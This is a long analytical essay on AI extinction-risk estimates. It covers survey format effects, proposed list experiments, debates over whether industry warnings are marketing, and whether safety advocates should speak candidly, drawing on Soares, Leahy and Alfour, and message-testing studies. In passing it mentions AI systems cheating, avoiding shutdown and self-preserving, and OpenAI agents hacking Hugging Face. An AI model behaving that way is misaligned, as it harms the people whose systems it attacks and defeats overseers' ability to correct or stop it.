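*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a 2023 study in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. When it asked for a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Respondents may have said 5% because they had no estimate and didn't want to rule anything out.

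Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This makes it unlikely that the AI Impacts median is just a result of how people typed their answers. But a 750,000-fold difference suggests that many people work out a number only when asked.

Answers also depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' broadest question. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Some of the difference may reflect two more years of AI progress, but people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than the average AI researcher.

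### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. He found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users control, and tended to think they could simply switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

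Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. He asked respondents about terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms. When Field gave respondents a short article to read, their opinions hardly changed, whichever article they got.

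Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people rated both. A person can honestly hold both views, because a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But if one of these people stated the first view in private and the second in public, an observer could easily mistake this for hiding their concern.

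### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. It asked for separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI becomes a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

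| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Like Christiano, an expert with exactly these views could truthfully give either of two figures, 2% for slow progress or 10% for rapid progress. The figures also can't replace AI Impacts' estimates, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not be existential, and a permanent loss of control that killed few people would not count toward these figures.

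The institute finished its survey before the summer's hacking incidents. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October, a month after the public warnings. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI.

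In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the questions differed, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if it is random.

AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys offer a small test of whether fear of ridicule was holding estimates down. Between the two surveys, hundreds of well-known people signed the statement about extinction, which should have made a high estimate less embarrassing. Yet the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. This is only weak evidence against hidden worry, because respondents answered privately in both years and AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two venues to six.

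People who publish their own estimates often give much higher ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The most worried people have the most reason to publish a number, so these high estimates don't show that either of them exaggerates.

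None of these surveys compares someone's confidential answer with what the same person says in public. Braghieri came closer by telling a random half of his students that others would see their answers. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI researchers on extinction risk.

### How a list experiment would work

AI company staff may not trust a promise of confidentiality, particularly if their employer could find out what they said. A list experiment, like the ones on climate scepticism, would give them more protection.

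Suppose a pollster recruits 1,000 AI company staff. A random half see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past three years." The other half see the same four and a fifth, "AI is at least 10% likely to cause human extinction." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, and the estimated share who agree with the fifth is:

share = average count with five statements − average count with four statements

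If the averages are 2.3 and 1.9, the difference is 0.4, so an estimated 40% of staff agree with the fifth statement. If only 25% agree when the pollster asks them directly, about 15% may be hiding their worry. Researchers can use the same method to look for hidden doubt. In an AI safety group, the fifth statement could be "AI is less than 1% likely to cause human extinction."

The extra privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 52%. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points. To halve the list experiment's margin, the pollster would need 4,000 people, nearly three times as many as signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

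The method also assumes that people count honestly and that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how they judge the other four. Anyone who agrees with all five reveals that they agree with the fifth, so the pollster has to choose a set of four harmless statements that few people would accept in full. Even a perfect result describes only a group, so it can't show whether a particular executive meant what they said.

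No published list experiment seems to have measured belief in extinction risk from AI, so the best evidence on hidden worry comes from direct questions and from reports by people such as Coxon.

### Serious in speech but not in action

Vaniver thought that the people whose inaction on AI safety prompted the original talks didn't feel the danger "coming for real", the way they might with climate change. Vaniver also described learning to notice which personal beliefs were "just the color of my banners" and which predicted anything. These remarks describe people Vaniver had come across, so they don't show how common the problem is.

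The general public shows a similar mismatch. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot doesn't contradict that fear much, because one person declining to use one would hardly change the risk. It is more surprising that so many people could expect AI to destroy humanity and carry on much as before.

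In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that one of the two main reasons people don't act on beliefs they report is that they do hold the belief, but it has too little detail to guide them. For example, many people believe in evolution because a teacher told them about it, but know little more than that all life has a common ancestor. They then reason in ways that contradict the theory because they don't understand what follows from it. Someone who has learned from the news that AI may kill everyone could be equally sincere and have no idea what to do about it.

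People sometimes don't believe what they say. They may be joking, showing support for their side, or mistaken about what they believe. Levy and colleagues tested this by asking people whether the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 people who said yes, 68% also said that global warming was a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who said no. Reporting the two groups together would have given a figure of about 19%.

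Pollsters could add a raccoon question to a survey about AI extinction. If excluding the people who said they believed in the raccoons sharply lowered the 53%, some of the reported fear would be insincere. If the figure hardly fell, thin belief would be a better explanation. Neither result would show what AI researchers believe, since they know far more about the subject than most of the public.

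### Is extinction talk marketing?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI because doing so helps them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies talk about enormous future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. Such talk also makes it seem that only the companies can handle the technology.

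Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing. He says American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who signed the 2023 call for a pause kept to it.

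The same things could have happened if the executives were sincerely afraid and also disliked regulation. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a rival, so failing to pause doesn't show whether its executives are sincere. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was and used it than that they had a secret plan.

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, argues that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, more of its leaders would join in. Elon Musk was the only person then running a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told a journalist that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone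 down his warnings, partly out of concern about what lawmakers would think.

This reply is convincing about the industry as a whole but less so about particular companies. Nvidia gains when people are calm about AI risk, whereas a company that keeps its models closed could gain if lawmakers came to see freely available models as dangerous. One of Obsolete's readers suggested that such differences in business strategy might explain why executives disagree.

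Obsolete also notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Obsolete mainly blames pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which would mean they had begun to understate the risk. But perhaps the two men no longer needed dramatic claims to attract money and engineers, or had become less worried. In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic planned to go public, Amodei called for a slowdown, which doesn't fit a steady move towards reassurance.

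Private testimony supports the view that stated concern about AI risk is sincere. An employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. Coxon likewise insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Outsiders can't check either insider's account, though Coxon was attacking the companies and had little reason to defend their honesty.

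An executive can be frightened of AI and also notice that saying so helps their company, so showing that a warning benefits a company doesn't show that the speaker disbelieves it. Internal messages in which executives put the risk near zero while publicly warning of extinction would be strong evidence that they disbelieve their warnings, but none seem to have become public.

### Pressure to sound worried

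People with no product to sell could also exaggerate the risks. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Pressure among safety researchers to agree with each other could explain this gap, but so could people who are worried about AI choosing to work on safety. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

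The survey of alignment researchers by Berg and colleagues is more suggestive, because people who think their colleagues expect AGI sooner than those colleagues really do may feel pressure to name an early date when talking to them. But the survey didn't record what respondents said to each other, so it can't show that anyone gave in to that pressure.

There is therefore a plausible reason to expect people in AI safety circles to inflate their risk estimates, but almost no one has directly measured whether they do. Organisers of a safety conference could test this by asking every participant for their P(doom), after telling a random half that their estimates will appear on their name badges. If that half gave clearly higher estimates, some participants would be overstating the risk to each other.

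### Judging people by what they do

Actions can be more convincing than words when they involve a sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic before his equity there vested. It is hard to believe that either was only pretending to care. But these sacrifices don't show whether they put the risk at 5% or 70%, and someone could do the same out of anger at an employer or a belief in free speech.

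Staying in the job is even weaker evidence of what a researcher believes about the risk, because people with very different estimates can both decide to stay. Suppose one researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 20% if they quit and 19.9% if they stay, because rivals will build the technology anyway and a careful employee can fix a few problems. With 8 billion people alive, that difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to 8 million lives saved on average, which is a reason to stay. A colleague who thinks the risk is zero may stay because the work is interesting and pays well.

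The first researcher's argument is also suspiciously convenient, since it justifies their keeping a highly paid job, but it may still be correct. To test it, someone could ask the researcher which problems they have fixed, and what would persuade them that their work was bringing the danger closer instead.

Other people may expect AI to replace humanity and not mind. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly said in private that superintelligent AI would be "just the next step in evolution", according to Obsolete. A person with that opinion could put the chance of human extinction very high and still work as fast as possible to build it.

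Savings are also hard to interpret, because a researcher who pays into a pension every month could hold almost any view of the risk. Someone who sees a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within ten years still sees an 80% chance of avoiding that and needing a pension, so they should save somewhat less but not stop. If they also expect AI to replace most workers and enrich shareholders, they might save more.

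### What interest rates can show

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to look for these beliefs in financial markets. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon. Borrowers then have to offer savers a higher interest rate. The argument rests on a standard equation, which in simplified form is:

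real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. A 20% risk of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, which would raise the real rate to 5.2%.

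Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that investors weren't expecting either an AI catastrophe or an AI boom within the next few decades. This evidence has an advantage over surveys because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong.

A high rate would be harder to interpret than a low one. In the example, growth of 4.2% with no risk of extinction would also give a rate of 5.2%, so the rate alone wouldn't show whether it reflected fear or optimism. Government borrowing and heavy spending on data centres can also raise rates.

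A low interest rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who are convinced that AI is dangerous own only a small part of the world's wealth, so their beliefs may barely affect prices. An investor who correctly bets on extinction can't collect afterwards, and gains only by spending more beforehand. Chow and colleagues could answer that an investor can profit earlier by selling long-term bonds before other people become worried and rates rise, but this works only if the others become worried in time.

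Market prices reflect what the people who set them expect. They can't show whether a particular AI researcher believes their own public estimate, because most researchers could sincerely disagree with the market.

### Whether there is a private belief to find

All these tests assume that people have a definite private belief to compare with what they say. Levy argues that people don't automatically know what they believe and have to work to find out. He cites experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers fairly easily manipulated people into claiming attitudes quite different from their real ones. People who sincerely report a belief can therefore be wrong about what they believe.

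Some philosophers say that "belief" covers more than one state of mind. Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual beliefs, which respond to evidence and guide action wherever they are relevant, from what he calls credences, which signal loyalty to a group and guide action only in some settings. On his account, a person could believe in extinction from AI as a credence, professing it with feeling at a safety conference but ignoring it when choosing a mortgage. Levy thinks there is only one kind of belief. He would say that this person either believes something with too little content to affect that choice or doesn't believe in extinction from AI at all.

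Levy's account is simpler, and it suggests a practical check. The person at the conference could be asked what would have to happen before AI could kill everyone, and what they would expect to see first. If they hold the belief without much detail, they will mostly repeat the conclusion. But an articulate person can learn good answers without believing them, as Vaniver's PhD student did with the argument for getting a degree.

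Levy also stresses that even experts have seen only part of the evidence in their own field and rely on colleagues for the rest. An AI researcher's risk estimate of 20% may combine a few direct observations of AI systems with trust in people who seem well informed. If two of those people change their minds, the researcher may sincerely say 10% next month, without new evidence about AI or pressure from anyone.

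Many people may have a settled opinion that AI is dangerous but no settled probability in mind. This fits the effects of question format and Tetlock's finding that preparing to face an audience changed people's private thoughts. If a researcher tells a journalist 10% and a friend 20%, they may have made up both figures on the spot from the same vague worry. That explanation would be much less plausible if they told the journalist that the danger was science fiction and told the friend that they had stopped planning for old age.

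## Whether advocates should state their full view of AI risk

Advocates who have a settled view of AI risk still have to decide how much of it to share. Suppose the researcher now works for a group that lobbies Congress, still puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and privately wishes companies would stop trying to build superintelligence. The group wants a law that makes companies report safety incidents. In a meeting with a legislator, the researcher can argue for that law alone or can add, "I'd rather you stopped companies from trying to build superintelligence at all, because I think there's a one-in-five chance it ends in catastrophe."

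### The case for moderation

Moderates would leave the addition out, because the legislator may be able to pass incident reporting this year but has little chance of passing a halt. In 2023, someone who had interviewed people in AI policy for a grant review reported that many of them argued for rules on the most powerful models by warning about AI-assisted bioweapons. Most of them did fear bioweapons, but they feared an AI takeover more. They led with bioweapons because warnings about them were easier to defend and seemed more likely to get a law passed.

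They also worried about losing credibility, including through other people's mistakes. If newcomers pitch a licensing scheme to congressional staff and get basic facts wrong, the staff may already associate the idea with amateurs when an experienced group brings a similar proposal six months later. The interviewer thought this effect was real, and had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost standing after talking openly about AI takeover. But the interviewer also suspected that policy advocates were keeping the Overton window from moving by pressing each other to stay inside it.

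In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht extends the argument to mass campaigns. Useful policies change as the technology does. For example, a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be unworkable now. Members of a popular movement tend to see a changed demand as a betrayal. Opponents can also blame careful experts for whatever protesters say, especially if the same donors fund both. Leicht prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists. But he objects to building a movement, and the researcher could tell a legislator "one in five" without starting one.

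Other moderates want a broad coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be what gets existential risk onto the agenda.

Buck Shlegeris works on safety measures that AI companies could adopt cheaply. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he says this moderate approach helps his own thinking because his listeners are mostly company staff who know a lot about AI and will notice a bad argument. People who campaign for drastic restrictions mostly talk to politicians and the public, who often won't notice one. Shlegeris accepts that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and he doesn't think the advantage shows that their strategy is right.

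Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing moderate-sounding things. He pointed to respected forecasts from around 2021 that put human-level AI at about 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Another commenter answered that a moderate strategy doesn't require moderate beliefs. Someone who expects extinction can still ask only for incident reporting, and can say in the same meeting that they expect extinction.

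### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, accused many moderates of publicly praising responsible scaling policies while privately believing that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped. Under such a policy, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if its safeguards are too weak. Leahy and Alfour argued that the moderates' public praise let AI companies present a halt as a fringe demand, and said people repeatedly told them that even most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

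Leahy and Alfour argued on moral grounds that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. Their practical claim resembles a threshold model. Each person who conceals the belief makes it harder for the next person to voice it, so advocates who feel constrained by the Overton window help keep it in place. They thought people should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chance of disaster, because political manoeuvring has more side effects than people expect and junior staff copy their leaders.

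The practical claim holds only if the hidden belief is as common as Leahy and Alfour said, and several replies disputed that. The two had called Paul Christiano's silence the most conspicuous. Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult. Another critic thought well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could cut the risk to below 5%, partly by forcing companies to stop when necessary. Someone who believes this can sincerely support the policies.

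A third critic said they would press a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but didn't want governments to impose a general pause. The critic compared this to climate change, saying that scientists had helped by stating that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. This reply partly supports Leahy and Alfour, because a legislator who heard the critic say only that a general pause was bad policy would not guess that the critic would press the button.

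### When leaving something out misleads

One commenter on the post takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in short conversations. People therefore wrongly assume the commenter takes none, but nobody would call the silence a lie.

Alfour answered his critics in a follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*. He counts as a lie any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omissions, accidents, and even bad arguments that a person sincerely repeats from their group, though he would excuse people who lie to protect their private lives. Such a broad definition creates a problem for Alfour himself, because most readers take "liar" to mean someone who says what they know to be false, so calling a sincere person a liar will predictably mislead them.

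A more useful test would be whether the missing belief matters to the listener's decision and whether the listener had reason to expect to hear it. Neither is true in the iron supplement example. If a legislator asks the researcher what worries them most, and the researcher answers "hacking", both are true of the unstated belief about extinction. A lobbyist arguing for one bill falls somewhere in between, because legislators know that lobbyists are selective.

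Some moderates say that silence is acceptable as long as they answer direct questions honestly, but the honesty of an answer can be hard to check. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, then recommended outside audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post thought this was a poor summary of what Matheny believed, while another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Matheny may not have known the probability, but he could still have told the senator whether he found the danger serious.

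### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more practical case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). By "courage" he means plainly naming what one thinks the real problem is. A courageous speaker can be polite, tell a senator that they needn't agree, and offer to work together on other things. His argument, including points he added in the comments, runs roughly as follows:

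1. Many advocates who are mainly worried about superintelligence talk about something else, because they expect it to go over better.
2. Listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to treat it as shameful.
3. When an embarrassed attempt fails, that is therefore poor evidence that a plain one would have failed.
4. Plain statements often go over well.
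5. Talking about something else does harm, because it uses up attention and makes listeners suspicious when the proposal doesn't fit the danger.

Soares concludes that advocates should say what they believe.

The first premise is well supported, since moderates describe doing this themselves. The second is plausible, and the smoke experiment showed how strongly other people's manner can affect someone's judgment of a danger. But the same influence can let a confident speaker make a false alarm convincing. The third premise follows from the second.

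On the fifth premise, Soares adds in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online companion to his book with Yudkowsky, that laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little about superintelligence. He also thinks there may not be time to lead people gradually from one subject to the other. Dean Ball's view that people who fear misuse and people who fear rogue AI need many of the same precautions is a partial answer. A law on incident reporting serves both groups, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. How much harm an advocate does by talking about misuse instead of superintelligence therefore depends on what the advocate thinks is necessary. The fourth premise needs the most evidence, and Soares offers some.

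### The dinner and the endorsements

At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he feared self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, and thought it could start within three years.

The story is a good example of pluralistic ignorance, because the guests had badly misjudged their listener. It is weaker evidence about whether plain speech persuades people, since the official was already worried. An official who accepts an invitation to dinner with Soares is also more likely than most to take the subject seriously.

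Soares's other evidence comes from people who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He recalled approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even if the seven were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise from about 29% to 96%. But few celebrities answered cold emails, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Soares couldn't give a full count because his table of attempts had "devolved into chaos".

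Praise for the book doesn't always mean agreement with its title. In a qualified statement, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Still, the endorsements count against the strongest form of the moderates' fear, that anyone who mentions extinction will be dismissed as ridiculous.

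Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly when Soares wrote. If their praise was more than politeness, there was more sympathy in Congress than the public record showed. But their refusal suggests that they also expected a public endorsement to hurt them. Moderates could reasonably treat that as expert evidence for their side, since it came from professional politicians.

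### Two readings of SB 1047

When some of Soares's friends were helping to draft SB 1047, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules, but they didn't take the advice. California's legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. One of the friends concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

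Soares thought the bill was too timid. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put America behind China, and that J.D. Vance said it would protect established technology companies from competition. He took these remarks to mean that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He asked why the drafters were requesting annual reports if they believed that everyone might die.

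Soares acknowledged that the veto doesn't favour either reading. If such a bill had a 70% chance of failing under both theories, its failure shouldn't change anyone's opinion of either one. The quotations don't help much, since neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote in California. Newsom gave another reason in his veto message, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But a veto message is also a public position, so that may not have been why he vetoed the bill. Some opponents did notice the talk of rogue AI, since they attacked the bill's "kill switch" as science fiction.

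In the comments, Shlegeris asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against the mild one. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So the two men were partly judging the bill by different goals. Suppose a mild bill has a 40% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while a blunt one has a 10% chance and would cut it by 3. On average, the mild bill cuts the risk by 0.4 points and the blunt one by 0.3, so the blunt one is better only if the benefit of the debate it starts is worth more than another 0.1 points, and nobody has measured that benefit.

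Whether candour works also depends on timing. The friend who helped to draft the bill was surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. Shlegeris thought the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares gave more credit to people who had spent two years speaking bluntly in Washington, and to demonstrations of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown. The reaction to the warnings of September 2026 doesn't settle this disagreement, because the summer's hacking incidents came before the warnings.

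### Treating a contested claim as obvious

Soares advised people to share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so, because listeners start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or is an ideologue. They also lose a natural opening to say, "Actually, that's not obvious to me. Why do you think so?" He prefers to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, for example by presenting "AI is a huge deal" as a simpler point than the idea that an AI might want to take people's resources.

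This fits Lewis's account of accommodation, since listeners rarely let a speaker treat the end of the world as a given. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend. He meant that people who argue all day about whether the risk is 25% or 90% can forget that they agree the situation is reckless, and then give elected officials vague answers.

People can also fail Soares's standard by exaggerating. One commenter agreed with Soares that people shouldn't sound ashamed, but didn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, so repeating the book's title would have misrepresented their view. The commenter suggested that people with this view could say that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Soares considers it cowardly to say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention if the speaker thinks the chance is large, but the same statement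 is candid if the speaker thinks the chance is tiny.

Advocates who are candid about the risk still have to decide what to say about policy. One commenter, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25%, said such people couldn't honestly announce that AI development "should stop", because a badly designed stop might make things worse. The commenter compared those who make that demand to Iranian leftists who confidently called for the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

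Other commenters thought courage should include moral condemnation. Geoffrey Miller argued that advocates should call the people building AGI evil, and someone else brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, answered that he took the risk very seriously and was happy to talk to people who disagreed with him, but not to people who compared him to Nazis. He might have kept talking to critics who said only that his work endangers everyone.

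### What the message tests found

Several groups have tested how the public responds to different warnings about AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method only ranks messages against each other, so someone who found all four alarming still had to pick one as the least compelling.

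A March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index of how strongly each harm moved people, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is probably relative, since the top harm scored 100, so 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved 14% of readers. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

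The same post compares a London protest about extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to the protesters because marching takes much more time than signing a petition. The post also mentions two results that favour candour. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A team of three at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. An argument that fails as a slogan may still persuade parliamentarians in a meeting, because they can ask questions for half an hour and have the power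 to act.

Starting with safer topics doesn't reliably attract supporters either. A former organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, described in a comment on Soares's post how the group had tried to recruit people through other grievances. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. The former organiser now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does. This is one person's experience, but the artists were the sort of allies that advocates of a broad coalition hope to attract.

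Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that evidence persuades people more than authority does. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In July, Engagious told its groups to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, it replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard. Both groups then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. The new script had other changes too, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the hacking story may not fully explain the difference.

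In the July groups, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, so moderates can apparently win support for a safety law without mentioning extinction. But voters also accept measures that sound more dramatic. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, as did 83% of Republicans. Opponents of SB 1047 had mocked the off switch, yet it was more popular than national-security testing of the most capable models, which 59% supported. Part of the difference may come from the format, since people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them.

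Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the people whom plain talk had failed to convince. In 2023 its researchers asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and about 31% disagreed with it. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
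| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| It sounds like science fiction | 2.9% |

At least among the public, advocates who fear being laughed at may have more reason to worry about objections to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Many more people objected to that comparison than laughed, and some of them might have accepted the warning without it. The "not yet" group may have shrunk since 2023, when one person pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message.

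Most of these tests compared topics, and an advocate can put jobs first without hiding anything. Engagious, for example, started with present harms and ended with the threat from AI itself. None of the tests examined Soares's claim that listeners notice when an advocate is holding something back. An experimenter could test this by having half the participants hear an advocate warn only about bioweapons and the other half hear the advocate's full view. A month later, everyone would learn the full view and rate how much they trusted the advocate.

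### Whether radicals help moderates

If blunt advocates make moderate ones look reasonable, a movement might benefit from having both. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments about animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement, but the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical demands. An advocate who calmly tells a senator that AI may kill everyone has an extreme message but ordinary tactics, so the experiments give little reason to expect such advocates to increase support for moderates.

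A study of real protests found a similar pattern. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The survey can't prove that the protests caused this.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees them as clearly separate. He doubts the public would see that separation in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. Friends of the Earth is old and well known, but few voters could name any AI safety group, let alone tell two apart.

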